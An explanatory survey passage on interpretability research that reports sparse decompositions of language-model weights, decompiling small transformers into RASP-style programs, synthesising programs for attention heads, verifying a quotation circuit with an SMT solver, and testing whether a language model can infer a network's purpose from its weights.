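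For example, if four inputs all feed four outputs with equal weights, the original matrix needs 16 connections, while a single intermediate unit needs only four in and four out. Real matrices rarely split this neatly, so the method chooses A and B to approximate the layer's outputs on a small sample of text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Researchers can then rank the units by their importance for a task and switch them off to find a circuit, as they would with neurons.

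For a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, the method needed a few thousand tokens of text to get close to the original model's predictions, compared with about a million for methods that train a replacement network. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. But in the large models they replaced only one matrix or, in one experiment, one feed-forward layer, so the results don't show that the method can make a whole large model sparse.

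Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse decompositions caused small errors to accumulate from layer to layer, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries without adding new ones reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model that Yan and colleagues trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion training tokens, compared with 21 million for the decomposed model. On two of four tasks, the two models gave circuits of comparable quality. On the other two, the decomposed model's circuits still passed the test of whether removing them harms performance, but removing the circuits of the model trained from scratch had little effect.

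This comparison favours decomposition less than it seems to. In the model trained from scratch, only about 68% of the weights were zero and activity was not limited, whereas Gao and colleagues set up to 99.9% of weights to zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the models with the most readable circuits. The readability of decomposed circuits has also been studied much less. Yan and colleagues examined six units in one circuit by reading the passages that activated them most. Four seemed to concern numbers or quantities, which fits the task of choosing a larger number, but this is far from a complete account like the one for closing strings.

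Ordinary language models may also have more usable structure than the case for sparse training implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler features. If this holds up, part of the benefit of sparse training may be available without it, although having few active neurons doesn't guarantee few connections between them.

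### Sparsity without geometry

The main lesson for BIMT is that a language model can have small, partly readable circuits even if its neurons have no positions. This fits the results for plain L1 on toy tasks. But none of these studies trained a sparse language model both with and without a penalty on connection length, so such a penalty might still help.

Small circuits also don't show that a model is modular. Gao and colleagues measured the size of each circuit separately. They did not measure whether circuits for different tasks use separate parts of the network, or whether the wiring falls into groups. The parts of a sparse network can still all be connected, with each task using a short path through them. Even the well-understood circuit for closing strings has more connections leading out of it than within it.

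The weights of the OpenAI models are public, so other researchers could calculate the models' modularity scores and compare them with those of shuffled copies, as Filan and colleagues did for image networks. They could also reorder the neurons to shorten the connections, as BIMT does, which would make any existing groups visible.

Training with a length penalty could also make computation faster at this scale. If the nonzero weights lay in compact modules, a graphics chip could skip the empty blocks between them and use its fast circuits on the rest. Gao and colleagues hope for a similar gain from mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into large parts and use only some of them at a time. It is unknown whether modules learned under a length penalty would be dense enough for this, since BIMT also makes connections within a module sparse.

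## Programs extracted from ordinarily trained transformers, 2026

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer can be translated into code because their designers restricted what training could produce. In 2026, several researchers tried to extract programs from transformers trained without those restrictions. They recovered whole algorithms from transformers with at most four layers, approximate programs for single attention heads in language models with up to three billion parameters, and a formally verified program for one behaviour on 1,280 prompts. In the larger models, the programs cover only a small part of what the model does, and it is harder to tell whether they describe how the model works or only match its answers.

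### A programming language modelled on transformers

RASP, on which Friedman and colleagues modelled their programs, is the work of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted state machines with L*. A variable in RASP holds a value for every position in a sequence. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, used their own dialect, D-RASP. With clearer variable names, this is their D-RASP program for finding the most frequent symbol in a string:

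```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The variable `token` represents each symbol as a list of zeros with a single 1. In a three-letter alphabet, a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0). The `aggregate` operation averages these lists over the positions read so far. For the string babcb, the average is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the share of each letter. The `project` operation turns these shares into a score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so b becomes the most likely answer.

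The empty list in the first line means that every position counts equally. To favour some positions over others, a program first uses `select`, which scores every pair of positions. For example, if the score is high only when one position comes just before the other, `aggregate` copies the previous symbol. An attention head performs both steps. The feed-forward layers correspond to element-wise operations, which compute a new value at each position from the values already there.

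### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, each on a single task, and rewrote them in D-RASP. The input to the first layer is the sum of a part for the symbol and a part for its position. An attention head multiplies the sum at one position by the sum at another, which expands into four products: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each product becomes a `select` line with its own table of numbers. The table's rows and columns stand for symbols or positions instead of neurons, so a person can look up how strongly the symbol `a` attends to the symbol `b`.

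Repeating this for every layer gives a program that computes exactly the same function as the transformer, provided that layer normalisation can be simplified. Layer normalisation divides the numbers at each position by a quantity that depends on the input, and the method has to replace that quantity with a constant. The method fails if this replacement changes the transformer's predictions too much.

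The exact program is usually far too long to read. In a transformer with four attention heads per layer, every variable passes through each head, so one variable becomes five. Giving each variable its own feed-forward function doubles this to ten. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it receives. A one-layer transformer becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

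Huang and colleagues therefore prune the transformer before they write out the program. They use trainable on/off switches, as Csordás and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did, but train them to preserve the transformer's own predictions. A switched-off connection carries a learned constant. They prune connections between whole components first and individual products inside each head last. They then try to replace the remaining tables automatically with standard ones, such as "same symbol" or "previous position".

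A program counts as a success if it matches the transformer's answer at every tested position on at least 90% of inputs. Successful programs did so on an average of 95% of inputs. For the most frequent symbol, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to the three lines above.

### What the programs compute

One transformer learned about balanced parentheses nested at most four deep. At each position, it had to list everything that may come next: an opening parenthesis, a closing one, or the end of the string. Its program, again with clearer names, has four lines:

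```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores = project(allowed)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line computes the shares of opening parentheses (o), closing parentheses (c) and the marker that begins every string (m). The second line allows an opening parenthesis next if o − c < 4m, a closing one if o > c, and the end of the string if o = c. After the start marker and "(()", for example, o is 1/2, while c and m are both 1/4. Since o − c is 1/4, which is above zero and below 4m = 1, either parenthesis may follow but the string may not end. The last two lines turn these results into a separate probability for each symbol.

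The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformer also averaged over the text, but it failed on long lists because it compared the average with a fixed threshold. The start marker avoids this problem because it occurs exactly once. Its share shrinks at the same rate as the contribution of a single parenthesis, so 4m always corresponds to four parentheses.

The second line still runs a small neural network, and the three rules are the researchers' interpretation of what it does. The researchers illustrate its behaviour with 11 sample inputs. Across the published programs, standard operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. The rest still contain learned numbers, which a person has to interpret, usually from plots. A short D-RASP program can therefore be harder to understand than its length suggests.

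Some programs are easy to interpret. To copy a string without repeated symbols, one transformer stores at each position the symbol before it. It then finds the position whose stored symbol matches the last symbol it wrote, and copies the symbol there. This ordinary transformer learned the same method as Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Program, a restricted transformer that used it on strings such as a1b2b2a. To sort 10, 15, 4 and 9, another transformer repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

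### Why longer inputs matter

Other researchers had conjectured that a transformer will handle inputs longer than its training examples if a short RASP program exists for the task. Huang and colleagues therefore expected to extract programs only from transformers that generalise to longer inputs. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. The table covers the transformer that generalised best on each task. A transformer counts as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of the longest inputs.

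| Kind of task | Tasks | Generalised | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested parentheses | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six transformers that failed on longer inputs yielded a program. One of them was trained to compute parity and another to do binary addition, tasks for which MIPS had extracted programs from RNNs. The parity transformer was right 94% of the time at the training lengths but only 63% of the time on the longest inputs, where guessing gives 50%. The addition transformer got only half the answers right even at the training lengths. These tasks are easier for an RNN because it can carry a single bit from step to step.

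A short program may still exist when the method fails to extract one. The five transformers that generalised on formal languages but yielded no program were correct on every test, though they relied on layer normalisation. One of them had learned to reject strings with three 0s in a row, a rule that an automaton can check with only four states.

Erratic answers on long inputs also can't fully explain why no program could be extracted from the other transformers. Six transformers were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, three of the six became simple enough to decompile. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with a constant still eliminated almost all agreement.

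It may be possible to extract a program from a transformer only at the end of training. Shortly before the end, the transformer trained to copy strings was 99.9% accurate on short inputs and 81% accurate on the longest, and the method could not decompile it. Once training finished, it was 99% accurate on the longest inputs, and the method extracted a clear program from it. Similarly, van Rossem and Saxe had found that the machine extracted from an RNN became finite only when the training error reached zero.

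The random starting weights also matter. For each task in the next table, Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers that differed only in random seed.

| Task | Generalised | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no symbol repeated | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no pair of symbols repeated | 10 | 7 |
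| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

Transformers that generalised were clearly more likely to yield a program, but at least three yielded one without generalising, and at least three did the reverse. For counting, only one of the ten transformers was readable, so someone who needs a readable one may have to train several.

### Different algorithms with the same answers

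A program can give the same answers as a transformer without using the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so one can tell almost nothing about which algorithm a network uses from its accuracy.

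The networks' internal activity was more informative. Sun and Toneva scored pairs of networks from 0, where a network is always more similar to its own variants than to the other network, to 1, where it is no more similar to its variants. The score averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For language models completing sentences with the right name, it averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

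Huang and colleagues build their programs from computations taken from the transformer itself, which is better evidence of how it works than matching answers alone. Their tests show that these computations are enough to reproduce most of its answers. Drori found that pruning on narrow sets of sentences can produce circuits that the model does not use. Huang and colleagues require agreement across the whole range of inputs for a task, which leaves less room for such mistakes. A transformer could still contain two mechanisms that give the same answers, and pruning would keep only one.

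### Python programs for attention heads

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for programs that each describe a single component. They studied every attention head in BERT-base and GPT-2 Small (144 heads each), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672).

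For each head, they recorded which words it attended to in simple stories and gave a summary to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how strongly the head attends from each word to every other. After receiving examples of the function's best and worst predictions, the model revised it once. The library of 1,664 programs cost about $150 to generate.

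To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare each predicted attention weight with the real one. They add up the smaller value from each pair and divide by the sum of the larger values. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first word and 20% to the previous one, while the program predicts 100% for the first word, the smaller values add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 67%. Since the attention from each word adds up to 1, a score of 70% means the program and the head agree on about 82% of the attention.

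The average score with the best program for each head was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. The appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, with no explanation for the difference. The programs fitted BERT less well. Its heads can also attend to later words, which makes their patterns harder to predict.

A program written for another head fitted better than the head's own program for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama. According to the appendix, the heads' own programs had an average fit of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, so most of the fit came from searching the library of programs. Many heads also have simple patterns, such as attending mostly to the first word, so a generic program can score well without capturing what distinguishes one head from another.

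Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the models, starting with the highest-scoring heads. Each program replaces only the calculation of where a head attends, and the learned weights still determine what the head copies from there. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that their programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of the heads.

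Hayes and colleagues also compared replacing the heads with deleting them, and the results make this claim doubtful. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion did about as little harm as replacement until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. If a model answers equally well without a head, the test can't show that a program reproduces what the head does. Hayes and colleagues suspect that most of the first heads they replaced in TinyLlama contribute little.

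The perplexity results support the programs better. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less harm than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the programs had an advantage only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Programs with the wrong kind of pattern increased perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5% to 10% of heads, so a wrong pattern can be much worse than none. The programs capture something the models use, but for far fewer heads than the multiple-choice results suggest.

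### A program that the model did not need

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a preprint from May extended in July, Somani (2026) aimed to prove statements about circuits using an SMT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To compare a circuit with a program, the solver searches for an input on which they give different answers. If it proves that none exists, the two are equivalent on the inputs considered.

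The solver was useful in a test on a circuit from Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. Somani generated a program for tracking quotation marks that agreed with every example used to select it, but the solver found an input on which the program and the circuit differed. Given a double quote between two exclamation marks, the program chose a double quote and the circuit chose a single one.

The exponentials and divisions in an ordinary transformer are hard for solvers to handle. Somani therefore trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on web text with simpler attention and activation functions, and removed layer normalisation by fine-tuning. The model's connections stayed dense, but these changes mean it is not quite an ordinary transformer.

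Somani first searched this model for small circuits that choose the right closing bracket or quotation mark. One bracket circuit was perfect on the 256 prompts used to find it, but got 247 of 256 new prompts right. Another, based on 512 prompts, got 255 of 256 right. A third was perfect on 512 new prompts, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections missed one of 512 prompts. Somani then stopped looking for a circuit that was both small and exact on new prompts, and built one for a fixed list of 1,280 quotation prompts, half with single quotes and half with double quotes.

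The quotation circuit used two attention heads. Somani replaced each head's attention pattern with a small program that uses only symbols and positions, then retrained the whole model to restore its performance. After two failed attempts and a bug fix, the model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. However, removing both programs at once did not change its decisions, so the programs were not necessary for this behaviour.

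Most of this bypass existed before retraining. In the original model, removing both heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct (98%), so other parts of the model could already do the task on those prompts. Retraining extended the bypass to the remaining 24. Somani also tried penalties meant to make the model depend on the programs. When the programs were missing, the penalties reduced the model's lead for the right answer but did not change which answer it chose.

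For the next attempt, Somani froze every parameter outside the two program heads. Removing the heads therefore removes everything that training changed, so training can't create or extend a bypass. Adjusting two numbers, the strength of each head's output, was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right. The final version also trained the weights that determine what each head copies. One of the two heads was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections: from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the program head, and from the head to the answer.

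Somani verified four properties of this circuit on the 1,280 prompts. It always chooses the right quotation mark, irrelevant changes to the text don't affect its choice, and each of its three connections is necessary. The choice also stays the same if every number in its final layer changes by up to 0.01. One could check the first property by running all the prompts, but the last requires a proof because it covers infinitely many changes.

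These results apply to the circuit on its own. The full model still has the backup route, so the programs affect its decision on only 24 of the prompts, or about 2%. The solver also found an error on a short input outside the list. The work gives a verified program for one behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, but Somani built that program into the model and does not claim that the original heads computed it.

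### Language models that read weights

A simpler approach is to show a network's weights to a language model and ask what the network does. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this for some small networks, for example by naming the game a network had learned to play. In November 2026, Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received all the weights as plain text and had no tools or way to run the network.

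Claude based some correct inferences on the numbers. These networks store running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each training step. Claude noticed values near 0.9³ = 0.729 and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, it named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It also found a real pattern in the last layer that separates the four vehicle categories from the six animal categories.

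To find out where the category names came from, Ahmed changed the order of one network's outputs, which moved the vehicles to different places in the list without changing the network's computation. Claude again found the four outputs that belong together, but it named them according to the usual order of CIFAR-10. It mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses, and all nine of its interpretations of category pairs were wrong. Claude had found the grouping in the weights but taken the names from what it already knew about the dataset.

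Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. It identified three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and thought the output for trees was the output for frogs. When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each part of a CIFAR-10 network, which reduced its accuracy to 8%, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

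At most, Claude identified what a network was for in these tests, and it did so reliably only when the dataset was famous. It did not extract an algorithm or explain a component. Most of the tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed also mentions Weight Oracles, a project that trained language models to read weights and let them use code for some of the calculations. Those models reportedly predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input, which would test more directly whether it can follow the computation.
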